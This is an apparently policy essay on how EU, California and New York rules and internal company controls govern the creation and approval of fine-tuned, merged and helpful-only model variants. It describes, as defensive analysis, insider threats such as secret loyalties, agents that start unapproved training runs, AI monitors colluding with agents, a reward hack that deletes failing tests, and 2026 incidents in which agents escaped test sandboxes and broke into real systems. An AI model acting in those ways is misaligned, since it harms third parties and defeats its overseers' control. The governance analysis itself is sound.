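The EU guidelines contain a numerical test for modifications, but it applies to other companies and not to the original developer. If a "downstream modifier" changes someone else's model, the European Commission regards it as the provider of the modified model only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses training compute:

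$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model.

The European Commission reasons that responsibility should move to the modifier because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that the threshold applies only to downstream actors. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

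The one-third compute threshold would be far too high as a test for internal variants. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. The fine-tuning runs behind Olmo 3 used about 1 to 11 percent of pretraining compute, and much smaller changes can make a model broadly misaligned.

### California lets the developer define a substantial modification

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and comply with a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The California Legislature did not define that phrase or require any particular measure, such as compute or test results.

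SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company could retrain an internal model, however extensively, without having to publish a report, as long as no third party gets access to it.

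Other provisions do apply to internal use. In its framework, the company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Kwon and Casper point out that "extensively" is also undefined. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The company can therefore decide whether use of the research fine-tune in the earlier example, which turns out to be good at finding bugs, becomes extensive when a second team gets access, when the model starts to run every night, or much later.

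Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The reporting requirement does not guarantee a new test of each variant. If a company judges its modifications too small to assess, its next summary will include no new assessment of them. The summaries are confidential. Amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of internal model assessments with these summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

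A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty gives the framework legal force, but it may also reward vague commitments. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to reassess a model after "significant" changes than a promise to reassess it after every fine-tune.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have gone further. Before starting a model's initial training, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill also set thresholds for derivative models, its category for models made from existing ones, but the governor vetoed it, so those thresholds never applied. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out both the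 procedures before training and annual audits by third parties.

### New York no longer mentions distillation

According to a client alert on JD Supra, the RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. A company that spent more than $5 million on compute for distillation could not have avoided the law by moving a large model's abilities into a small one.

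That clause is no longer in the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The amended text counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", but does not mention distillation.

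Under this definition, a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model, however little compute the fine-tuning takes, because the parent's compute counts towards its total. The teacher's compute does not obviously count towards the total for a distilled student that starts from its own small base model. By the estimate given earlier, pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, which is 1/400 of the threshold. On a plain reading, such a student falls outside both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, even if it has learned dangerous behaviour from a covered teacher.

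Otherwise New York's rules on modification are nearly the same as California's. The developer decides what "substantially modified" means, reviews its assessments before extensive internal use, and reports on internal-use risk every three months. But a developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the agreement of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. According to Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

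Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it after any "material change" to what they reported. A new variant would not by itself require renewal under the contents listed by the New York State Senate, because these cover only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. However, the office can require more information and adopt further reporting rules, so it could define a substantial modification without another act of the legislature.

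### Small changes that add up

Kwon and Casper argue that all these rules share a weakness. The developer decides which changes are material and can judge each one separately. In their example, a company assesses a system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it every day, connect it to new tools and change how they use it. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, but the company has called each change immaterial and has to disclose nothing beyond the quarterly summary. Internal models are especially prone to this because no customers need a stable version.

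The wording of the EU Code gives a company less room to compare each new variant only with the one before it than Kwon and Casper's account suggests. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the explanation in the Model Report still holds. That explanation describes the model as it was at the last full assessment, so a comparison with the previous variant alone would not settle the matter. The problem remains in practice, because the company makes the comparison itself and an outsider would rarely know how. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify a comparison, so a developer could write into its framework that it will compare new variants with either the last fully assessed model or the previous variant.

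An example with the EU's one-third figure shows how much the method matters. The threshold concerns downstream modifiers, and its use here for a company's own models is purely an illustration. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model ten times, each time starting from the previous result and using 4 percent of the original training compute. No single run comes near 33.3 percent. Together they use

$$10 \times 4\% = 40\%$$

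After eight runs the total is 32 percent, and the ninth takes it to 36 percent, past the threshold. If the company looks at each run alone, it never has to stop. With runs of 0.9 percent, about the share of one supervised fine-tuning run on the larger Olmo 3 model, the total would cross one third at the 38th run.

The result also depends on how the variants relate to each other. If the company makes ten separate fine-tunes from the same parent, each contains only 4 percent of extra training, and a total of 40 percent describes the company's activity but not any one model. If it then merges all ten, the merged model draws on the whole 40 percent, even though the merge itself used almost no compute. A useful counter therefore has to follow each variant's lineage:

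$$S(v) = \frac{1}{C_0}\sum_{r \in R(v)} c_r$$

Here $C_0$ is the compute used to train the original model, $R(v)$ is the set of training runs that contributed to variant $v$ since the last full assessment, and $c_r$ is the compute of each run. A run that reaches the variant through two parents counts once. This formula is also an illustration and does not come from any of the laws.

Behaviour can drift in the same way. Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests when the company assesses it, and each of the ten fine-tunes adds one percentage point. A rule that permits an increase of up to two points over the previous variant would approve all ten, and the last would comply with 12 percent. If the rule compared each variant with the assessed model, the third would fail. Comparing with the assessed model also makes the drift easier to detect. In a test of 330 requests, one percentage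 point is about three answers, which could be chance, but over all ten fine-tunes the number of harmful answers rises from about 7 to about 40.

### Counters, capability triggers and fixed dates

The laws already require a running total of training compute, but only to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. California and New York add fine-tuning compute to the original total to decide whether a model is covered. The European Commission expects providers below 10²⁵ operations to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify it within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. Once a model has passed the threshold, further training has no effect under these rules. A company could use the same running total to decide when a new assessment is due. The main advantage is that others can check the total against records of computing jobs.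 Kwon and Casper make a similar case for mechanical limits, using the compute spent on running a model as their example. They consider such limits harder to game but accept that they may not track risk.

Kwon and Casper also discuss triggers based on what a model can do, such as sophisticated deception or advanced biological skills, and on how a company uses it. A use-based trigger might apply when a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. The table compares how the triggers would apply to five kinds of change.

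| Change | Cumulative compute counter, set at one third | Tests compared with the last assessed model | Trigger based on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten successive fine-tunes of 4% each | New assessment at the ninth | New assessment once results pass a set limit | None |
| One cheap fine-tune that causes broad misbehaviour | None | New assessment, if the tests cover that behaviour | None |
| Average of two checkpoints from the assessed model's own pretraining | None | New assessment, if the tests cover what changed | None |
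| A classifier switched off, with the same weights | None | New assessment, if staff test the whole system | New assessment |
| More users and permissions, with the same weights | None | Probably none | New assessment |

Compute is too weak a signal to be the only trigger. Tests can detect more kinds of change, but they take time for every variant and depend on choosing the right questions. They should cover propensities as well as capabilities, as the Code's triggers do. Kwon and Casper add that companies might train models to pass the tests, and that regulators would have to update the criteria as capabilities improve. They consider triggers based on use well targeted, but regulators would depend on companies to report that use honestly.

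Of these remedies, only a fixed review date does not require anyone to notice a change, but it can delay detection. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, reviews every three months would find it after about 45 days on average, and reviews every six months after about 90. Staff may rely on the model throughout that time. The review also has to include tests of the variants then in use, because a summary of old assessments would only repeat earlier results.

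The remedies work best together. A company could compare each variant with the last fully assessed model before promotion, treat new permissions or reduced safeguards as sufficient reason to reassess, and use a compute counter and a quarterly review to catch what those checks miss. The EU Code would allow all of this because it lets the company choose its trigger points. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make the company's commitments enforceable once they were in its published framework.

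### No rule names an approver for a new variant

These laws require assessments and reports, but none of them specifies who inside the company must approve a new variant. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a company's framework to describe its internal governance practices and how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by people inside or outside the company. This implies that someone has authority to permit a modification, but the company decides who.

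The Code of Practice requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee and make a senior executive responsible for monitoring risk management, provided that executive does not also run research or product development. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed. Under the Code, a Framework or Model Report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, but those approvals apply to the documents, not to each checkpoint. If a company considers a variant too minor to affect its Model Report, the Code does not appear to prevent the engineer who trained the variant from approving its use.

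## Who signs off on a new variant

An engineer who can approve her own variant faces no real check, so a company has to decide who else must agree before she starts training and before anyone uses the result. The most directly relevant public proposals are from two groups. Stix and colleagues wrote one at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own). The other is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Both are recommendations without legal force. Any rules below without a named source are illustrations.

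### From a request to a training job

A request should come from a named employee and identify the parent checkpoint, the data, the method, the compute and the intended users. The variant does not exist yet, so the reviewer can only read the data and the recipe, look up the parent's test results, and decide which tests the variant must pass later. Approval to create a variant is therefore a narrower decision than approval to promote it, and the two should require separate signatures.

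A reviewer can refuse only if her refusal stops the job and brings her no penalty. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who stay independent by reporting to the board, working outside the product and safety teams, and having no incentives that depend on developing or deploying models. Similar conditions would suit variant reviewers. To test whether a power to refuse is real, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a project. If reviewers have approved thousands of requests and refused none, the company should find out why.

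A written rule does little if anyone with a login can start a job. Multi-party authorization builds the rule into the software, so that a job cannot start until two or more people approve it. On a training cluster it could work like this:

1. The engineer submits the job. The scheduler, the program that assigns computing jobs to machines, calculates a digital fingerprint of the exact parent, data, code and compute limit.
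2. The scheduler sends the request to approvers from a list that excludes the engineer and anyone who reports to her.
3. Each approver signs the fingerprint with a personal hardware key.
4. The scheduler checks the signatures and issues a token that permits this one job and expires after a week.
5. If anyone changes the data or the code, the fingerprint no longer matches and the job needs new signatures.
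6. The scheduler stops the job at the compute limit and saves the weights where only the approved users can read them.

Stix and colleagues suggest expiring tokens and audit logs among their controls for internal systems. Any way of creating new weights without the scheduler would defeat the arrangement. Merging models, for example, takes only an ordinary server with enough memory and permission to read the parent models' weights, so the two-person rule has to cover copying weights as well as starting jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a company may protect its public product well while leaving its training infrastructure, weight storage and experiment tracking comparatively exposed.

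There is little public evidence on the extent to which companies use such controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a generic frontier company uses multi-party access for its most sensitive assets, but this assumption concerns access and does not show that any company requires a second person to approve a fine-tune.

### Four ways to assign the decision

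| Who approves | What this can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The team lead | Badly planned runs, and an engineer acting without her manager's knowledge | The lead works to the same deadline and may approve her own projects |
| Two people, through multi-party authorization | One insider acting alone, or an intruder with one stolen account | Both sign without reading, or they collude |
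| An independent safety reviewer | Risky changes that a team under pressure would accept | The reviewer may lack specialist knowledge, or managers may overrule her |
| A company-level board | Major decisions that senior managers would otherwise make alone | The board relies on what staff tell it and meets too rarely for routine changes |

For most small experiments, the team lead is best able to judge whether a request makes sense, but she is a poor judge of whether her own team should accept a risk to finish on time. A second approver from the same team helps only if that person reads the request. If two approvers each miss a planted flaw 30 percent of the time and work independently, both miss it 9 percent of the time. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the flaw still gets through 30 percent of the time.

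The same attack may also compromise two approvers from one team. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) introduces the problem with a hypothetical case in which foreign spies send deceptive messages to a company's staff and obtain the credentials of several pretraining engineers. A rule that any two of those engineers can satisfy would not stop the spies. The company can reduce this risk by drawing approvers from different teams.

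An independent safety reviewer brings different incentives, but people with the necessary expertise often come from the teams whose work they would review. Gomez and colleagues discuss the same problem for auditors, who may end up checking controls they helped design, and mention cooling-off periods as a remedy. A company-level board makes sense for a handful of decisions a year, but it cannot read the data for every fine-tune. If it tried, it would probably end up approving variants based on summaries.

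### Apollo's oversight board and the creation of models

Stix and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for internal deployment between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of the company's technical and governance staff would test a new system and apply the safeguards the company has committed to. It would then send a report and a system card to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board could ask for more tests or consult outside experts before deciding whether the company may use the system internally. If it agreed, it would write a usage policy specifying which staff and which AI systems get access, and for what purposes. The team would switch on access only after that. Both bodies would continue to monitor the system, since internal systems may stay in use for a long time and change during that time.

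The board would consist of outside experts or, once a system raised national security concerns, officials from selected government agencies. Stix and colleagues favour outsiders because they have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. They acknowledge that an external board can still fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's previous board.

This board reviews a model only after its weights exist, but it could still influence the creation of new variants indirectly. The usage policy sets the purposes for which staff may use an approved model, so the board could forbid further training of that model or restrict that training to named teams. This would cover variants descended from an approved model, but not those made from a checkpoint the board never reviewed.

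The proposal's security baseline goes further. Stix and colleagues want companies to set up their infrastructure so that no employee can run large, unmonitored fine-tuning runs. An employee could still run a large job under monitoring or a small job without it, and a small job is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Monitoring is also weaker than approval because it begins once the job is running. Stix and colleagues recommend multi-party authorization and the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons as models for controlling access to internal systems and their use. A company could also require multi-party authorization to start a training run, which would turn the baseline into an approval rule.

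An appendix to the proposal describes a closer precedent, the licensing of nuclear test reactors in the United States. Anyone who wants to build one first needs a construction permit, based on a preliminary safety analysis. Running the reactor requires a separate operating licence, with a final safety analysis and a physical security plan. An AI developer could copy the two stages on a much smaller scale by requiring a short analysis of the planned data and method before training a variant, and a full report with test results before using it.

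### Forethought's case for more signatures on larger runs

Forethought worries that someone inside a company could train a model to secretly serve them, or obtain a powerful model without safeguards. Its first defence is separation of duties, in which different teams would control different stages of development and several people would review all the code. Separate human teams would stay in charge of these stages even after AI systems could do all the work.

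It also considers what AI systems should do when staff ask them for help with dual-use research, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Training a model without refusals, for example, could be part of a safety test or part of a plot, and the AI system cannot easily tell which. Forethought suggests two possible rules:

- The company allows such work by default but logs it. Reviewers later examine the log and compare the work with the official duties of the person who did it.
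- The company trains its AI systems to refuse such work until several people have explicitly signed off on it.

Forethought would require more signatories and a deeper review for projects that use a lot of compute, because these projects are more likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards, or a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect.

High compute is a good reason to require more signatories, but a variant shouldn't be exempt just because it used little compute, since even a small fine-tune could produce a helpful-only copy of the company's best model. The parent model's capability therefore matters at least as much as the compute used to change it. Forethought notes that technical staff frequently fine-tune models for their research and that any such job could produce a model that violates the developer's own specification. It says the problem needs more research.

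Forethought's proposals address the creation of new variants more directly than Apollo's board does. Forethought also suggests that regulation could require companies to seek approval before certain dangerous developments, as well as before deployments. None of the laws discussed earlier requires such approval for new variants.

### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

A new variant needs approval before its weights are created and review afterward, because some harms begin as soon as the weights exist and others can be found only by testing the weights.

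| Harm | Approval before training | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune weakens refusals by accident | Can make later tests a condition | Tests of the finished variant can find the loss |
| An insider makes a private helpful-only model | A second person can refuse | Comes after the insider has the weights, but may deter others |
| Someone trains a secret loyalty into a model | A check of the data may find it | Tests of the finished model often miss it |
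| A misaligned agent starts a training run | The scheduler can block the job | Depends on how quickly staff notice and act |
| An experiment drifts into wide use | Can limit who gets access | Access records can show the spread |

The evidence on secret loyalties favours checks before training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes with a planted loyalty to a particular person or group. Auditors who could only question the finished models did poorly. Knowing whom the model was meant to serve helped, but detection remained low overall. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. This may not work for distillation, where harmless-looking data can transmit a teacher model's traits, so an approver would also have to check the teacher.

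The speed of response also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A company that responded as quickly to a bad 36-hour fine-tuning job (the length of one run on the larger Olmo 3 model) would stop it with about 8 percent of the work done. A small adapter that trains in an hour would already be finished, and someone could have copied it.

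Staff also have to notice the problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate, from figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, that less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches human safety reviewers. Automated monitors check far more, but they do not cover everything and sometimes fail.

Internal audit is slower still, though it can reveal whether people follow the procedure. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors search the change logs for undocumented or unauthorised changes to training code, and start an unscheduled review if the company has deployed a model without the required safety sign-offs. A rapid review of this kind takes six to eight weeks. Auditors must first know that a run took place, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside auditors may not hear of major unannounced runs by default. Mandatory sign-off helps because auditors can compare the list of approved runs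 with the cluster's record of computing jobs and ask the company to explain any job missing from the list.

### Why the rule must bind executives

Forethought regards insiders, particularly senior executives, as the most significant threat. Executives may already have permission to use models without safeguards or to change how a model is trained, and if they do not, they can demand it. An engineer is in a poor position to refuse such a demand from the chief executive. If the scheduler requires signatures from two other people before it starts the job, it matters less whether the engineer refuses.

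The same protection has to cover changes to the sign-off rule. If the scheduler requires two signatures but one administrator can edit the list of approvers, an executive needs to persuade only that administrator. To prevent this, the company could require at least as many signatures to change the list as it does for its largest training run, from people who report to different managers, and automatically notify the board of any change.

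The rule lets executives propose any run, but they must convince others who have read the request. Executives could object that they answer for the company and must be able to act. However, the rule also protects them, because an account that could start any job alone would be an obvious target for hackers.

No technical rule can fully restrain someone who can dismiss the approvers or have the system rebuilt. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that this is harder when the safeguards are well established and convincingly justified, and that some, such as government oversight, are outside any one leader's control. It also recommends that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try under realistic conditions to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty. The exercise could include a pretend order from an executive to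 skip sign-off.

Auditors would need to examine the system as well as the policy. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax as a warning. The credit agency had documented procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

### Training runs started by AI agents

Approval rules written for employees may not work for much longer. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to begin a costly training run or deploy a model, but Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon start to delegate these to agents too.

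An agent that can start training has the kind of access that makes a human insider dangerous. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea of insider risk to AI models and notes that authorised access can include a special understanding of how an organisation works. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotaging the training of the next generation of models among the covert actions an internal model might take.

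Stix and colleagues mention that an AI system could be treated as a "principal", with its own identity and access rights. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log shows her name on jobs she may never have seen, and the scheduler may treat the agent's approval as hers. If the agent had its own account, it could prepare and submit requests, but the scheduler could block it from approving them. A named employee would take responsibility for each request, and other people would approve it. A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for these human approvers, because Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them.

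Agents could still run small experiments within a compute budget. Agents that can work together should share one budget, since a hundred agents with 0.1 percent of pretraining compute each could together use 10 percent. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much compute agents can allocate at their own discretion and which decisions are reserved for people, and to describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

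Human approval is a weak safeguard if people sign whatever an agent puts in front of them. To measure this, Pistillo and colleagues suggest inserting flawed proposals from agents and recording how many the human approvers reject. They draw on airport security, where the US authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. If a company's approvers reject 15 of 20 flawed proposals, the measured rate is 75 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent. The measured rate may also be too high, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

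### Appeals and emergencies

An engineer whose request is refused needs a way to appeal, or she will look for a way around the system. Her appeal should go to a more senior body and include the original refusal. If she could resubmit the request to another reviewer of the same rank, she could keep trying until someone agreed. Reviewers also need a way to object if a manager overrules them. Stix and colleagues recommend internal channels for raising concerns and an anonymous reporting platform run by an independent third party. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors check whether the company went ahead with any deployment despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns.

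Stix and colleagues also propose emergency plans, developed with governments, but these cover incidents, not urgent requests to train a model. Many urgent problems do not require a new variant. If a model in use starts to behave dangerously, the quickest response is to switch it off or restore the previous checkpoint. One person on duty should be able to do either without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop usually does no harm beyond a delay.

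The company may sometimes need new weights within hours, for example because users have found a way around a model's refusals and the older version has the same weakness. An emergency rule could shorten the review but still require two people to approve the change. Their approval might last 72 hours, after which the company would restore the old model unless the normal approvers had agreed to keep the new one. The company would still have to run the basic safety tests first, even for a fix meant to make the model safer.

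### Three requests

The tiers in this table are illustrative and do not come from any law or company policy. The compute figure is the running total along the variant's lineage since the last full assessment. Variants with deliberately weakened safeguards would need additional rules.

| Tier | Creating a variant | Promoting a variant | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1% of the original compute | Use within one team | One person other than the requester |
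| 2 | More than 1% and up to 10%, or any parent without a full assessment | Use by several teams | The team lead and an independent safety reviewer |
| 3 | More than 10%, or any run by an agent outside its budget | Use across the company, or permission to start training runs | The tier 2 approvers and a company-level board |

Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune an assessed product model on 20,000 sample answers to study how it expresses uncertainty. The job takes 0.2 percent of the original compute and five colleagues will use the result, so it falls in tier 1. Her team lead reads the recipe and a sample of the data and approves the job the same day. The scheduler saves the weights in the team's own storage and deletes them after 60 days unless someone renews the approval. Automated tests check the model's refusals and its choices as an agent before the five colleagues get access. A safety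 reviewer later examines a random selection of tier 1 jobs, as Forethought suggests for dual-use work. If the engineer keeps training each result further with the same amount of compute, the sixth run brings the total to 1.2 percent and moves her request to tier 2.

**A merge for company-wide coding.** A team wants to merge a coding specialist with the company's general assistant. Both parent models have been fully assessed and the merge needs no training, so one approval is enough to create it. The team tries ten different proportions of the two models. Using the result across the company is a tier 3 decision.

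Suppose the two parent models comply with 2 and 3 percent of harmful requests, and the merge that codes best complies with 9 percent. The safety reviewer rejects it. The team then submits a merge that contains less of the specialist model, codes slightly worse and complies with 3 percent. After this merge also passes the agent behaviour tests, the reviewer and the team lead sign off. The board then approves it for coding but not for starting training runs. The old assistant stays available in case staff need to switch back.

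An agent working on the company's coding model plans a reinforcement-learning run on 224 GPUs for 21 days. This matches the extended reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, which used about 11 percent as much compute as pretraining. The scheduler blocks the job because it exceeds the agent's budget. An engineer takes responsibility for the request and sends it to the tier 3 approvers.

The safety reviewer examines the code that scores the model's answers and finds that a program can earn full marks by deleting the tests it fails. The engineer corrects the code, which changes the job's fingerprint, so everyone who has already signed must sign again. The board approves the run in three one-week stages, each limited to about 37,600 GPU-hours. After each stage, the scheduler pauses the job until the reviewer has tested the latest checkpoint.

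The agent can follow the results and suggest changes, but it cannot alter the data, the scoring code or the limits. Anyone on duty can stop the run at any time, but restarting it requires the full set of signatures. After training, the weights stay in restricted storage, and the engineer has to make a separate request before anyone can use the model for regular work.

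## Variants with weakened or removed safeguards

Developers deliberately weaken or remove the safeguards on some models. A compute threshold would miss many of these variants, and the laws described earlier neither forbid them nor specify who must approve them. The rules in this section are therefore proposals or illustrations.

### Why developers make them

The main reason is that refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a model is able to complete a share $c$ of a set of dangerous tasks and refuses a share $r$ of them. If the refusals fall evenly on tasks it can and cannot do, the test records a score of

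$$s = c\,(1 - r)$$

A model that could complete 60 percent of the tasks but refuses 90 percent scores 6 percent, the same as a model that could complete 20 percent but refuses 70 percent. The difference in capability matters because an attacker might get around the refusals, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Evaluators can't simply correct for the refusal rate $r$, since a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often. A helpful-only model has an $r$ close to zero, so its score is a better estimate of the share of tasks it could complete, $c$, provided that the extra training has not damaged its skills.

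Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both report tests of this kind. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 snapshots with broad safety training. Comparing these with the helpful-only snapshots can show when a capability appeared and whether safety training later hid it.

Developers also need these variants to build classifiers, which learn from examples of the text they should block, because a model that refuses will not write many such examples. Some classifiers are themselves variants. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company reused its worst-case risk estimates for the parent models because the fine-tuning added no biological or cybersecurity data. Reusing the parent's results is reasonable for dangerous knowledge,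 which such training is unlikely to add, but would not work for refusals, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken.

Safety researchers can also use these variants to test safeguards separately. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes testing safeguards one at a time to find the weak ones, and together to see how the whole system behaves. Testing refusals alone requires switching off the classifiers, and testing the classifiers alone is easier with a model that does not refuse.

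### New weights or a changed setting

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, while classifiers are separate from them. The Frontier Model Forum treats access controls, which determine who can use a model and what the model can reach, as another category. A company can weaken any one of these safeguards without changing the others, and the consequences depend on which one it weakens.

| | Trained refusals removed | Classifiers switched off |
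|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The settings of the service that runs the model |
| How to reverse it | Delete every copy of the new weights | Switch the classifiers on again |
| What a thief gains by copying the weights | A model that already complies | Nothing extra, because the classifiers are not in the weights |
| Where to enforce approval | The scheduler that starts training jobs | The service that gives people and agents access |

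A scheduler that requires two signatures for each training job would catch changes to safeguards made through training, but not those made in the settings of the service that runs the models. That service therefore needs its own approval step, and it could restore the normal settings automatically after a fixed time.

The distinction also lets reviewers negotiate which safeguards to remove. A researcher who needs a model that complies with hacking tasks may not need one that helps with biological weapons. The company could leave the biology classifiers on, or remove refusals only for the subject of the test. It would still have to test the other refusals afterwards, because fine-tuning can affect behavior beyond the subject of the training data.

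### Three rules for helpful-only models

The strictest rule is never to train a general helpful-only model. Forethought, which calls such models "guardrail-free", lists this as the most fundamental way to prevent unauthorised access, since nobody can steal or misuse weights that do not exist. But a ban would stop only the helpful-only models that people openly request. Forethought acknowledges that ordinary research fine-tuning could still produce one. Companies would also still have their base models, which have had no refusal training.

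The main objection to banning these variants is that the remaining ways to test for dangerous skills could make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators would have to get past the finished model's refusals, and if they failed, they would not know whether the model lacked the skill or they had given up too early. They could test the base model instead, but it does not reliably follow instructions and lacks any skills added by later training.

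A ban would also make the remaining safeguards more important. Forethought argues that if nobody is supposed to have access to a dangerous capability, it is essential that nobody can get around the guardrails, because a person who did could be the only one with access. It considers exclusive access by a single actor the worst outcome for coup risk.

A second rule, which has come up in public discussion of Forethought's proposals, is to make a variant for a stated test and delete it afterwards. This greatly shortens the time in which someone could steal or misuse it. If a company runs three tests a year and keeps each variant for 14 days, the weights exist for 42 days, or about 12 percent of the year. Remaking the variant takes little compute, but the new copy may not behave exactly like the old one, which is a problem if someone later finds a mistake in the test. The recipe and data also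 remain after the weights are deleted, and an insider who has them can remake the variant, so the company has to restrict access to them too.

The third rule is to keep a helpful-only model but control its use. Forethought suggests either allowing access only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or requiring permission from several people. A company could do both. Keeping the model would let researchers repeat old tests and give the security team one known model to protect instead of a series of temporary ones. However, the weights would be a permanent target, and an interface does not stop an administrator who can copy them directly. Interface-only access also rules out research that requires the weights, such as studying the model's activations or training it further.

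The case for a ban is strongest for a helpful-only model that staff could use for everyday work, because the company can train a useful internal assistant without removing all its refusals. For safety tests, a temporary variant behind a logged interface gives evaluators most of what they need at less risk than a permanent one. A permanent copy makes sense only if people need it so often that repeatedly deleting and remaking it would create more chances for mistakes than keeping it would.

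For research on refusals themselves, a company could start from a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum describes filtering such knowledge out of the training data or removing it later, which is called unlearning. It warns that a small amount of fine-tuning may restore what unlearning removed. Starting from such a model would therefore reduce the harm from a stolen variant, but the company would still need to guard it.

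### The 2026 evaluation incidents

Three organisations discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had attacked real systems or people during cybersecurity tests. The best known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

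Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before and after release, also reports in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

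| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models involved | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Trained safety behaviour | Not fully described | In place | No change reported |
| Classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Meant to be blocked | Meant to be blocked | Allowed on purpose |
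| Named approver of these settings | None | None | None |

Anthropic states that its models were not helpful-only, so a ban on helpful-only models would not have prevented its incidents. OpenAI lists the layers missing around its models, including classifiers, the usual system prompts and an automatic review of risky actions, but does not say how much refusal training the research model had. Nothing in the other two accounts suggests that a ban would have prevented the incidents they describe. Most of the known changes were to settings around the models.

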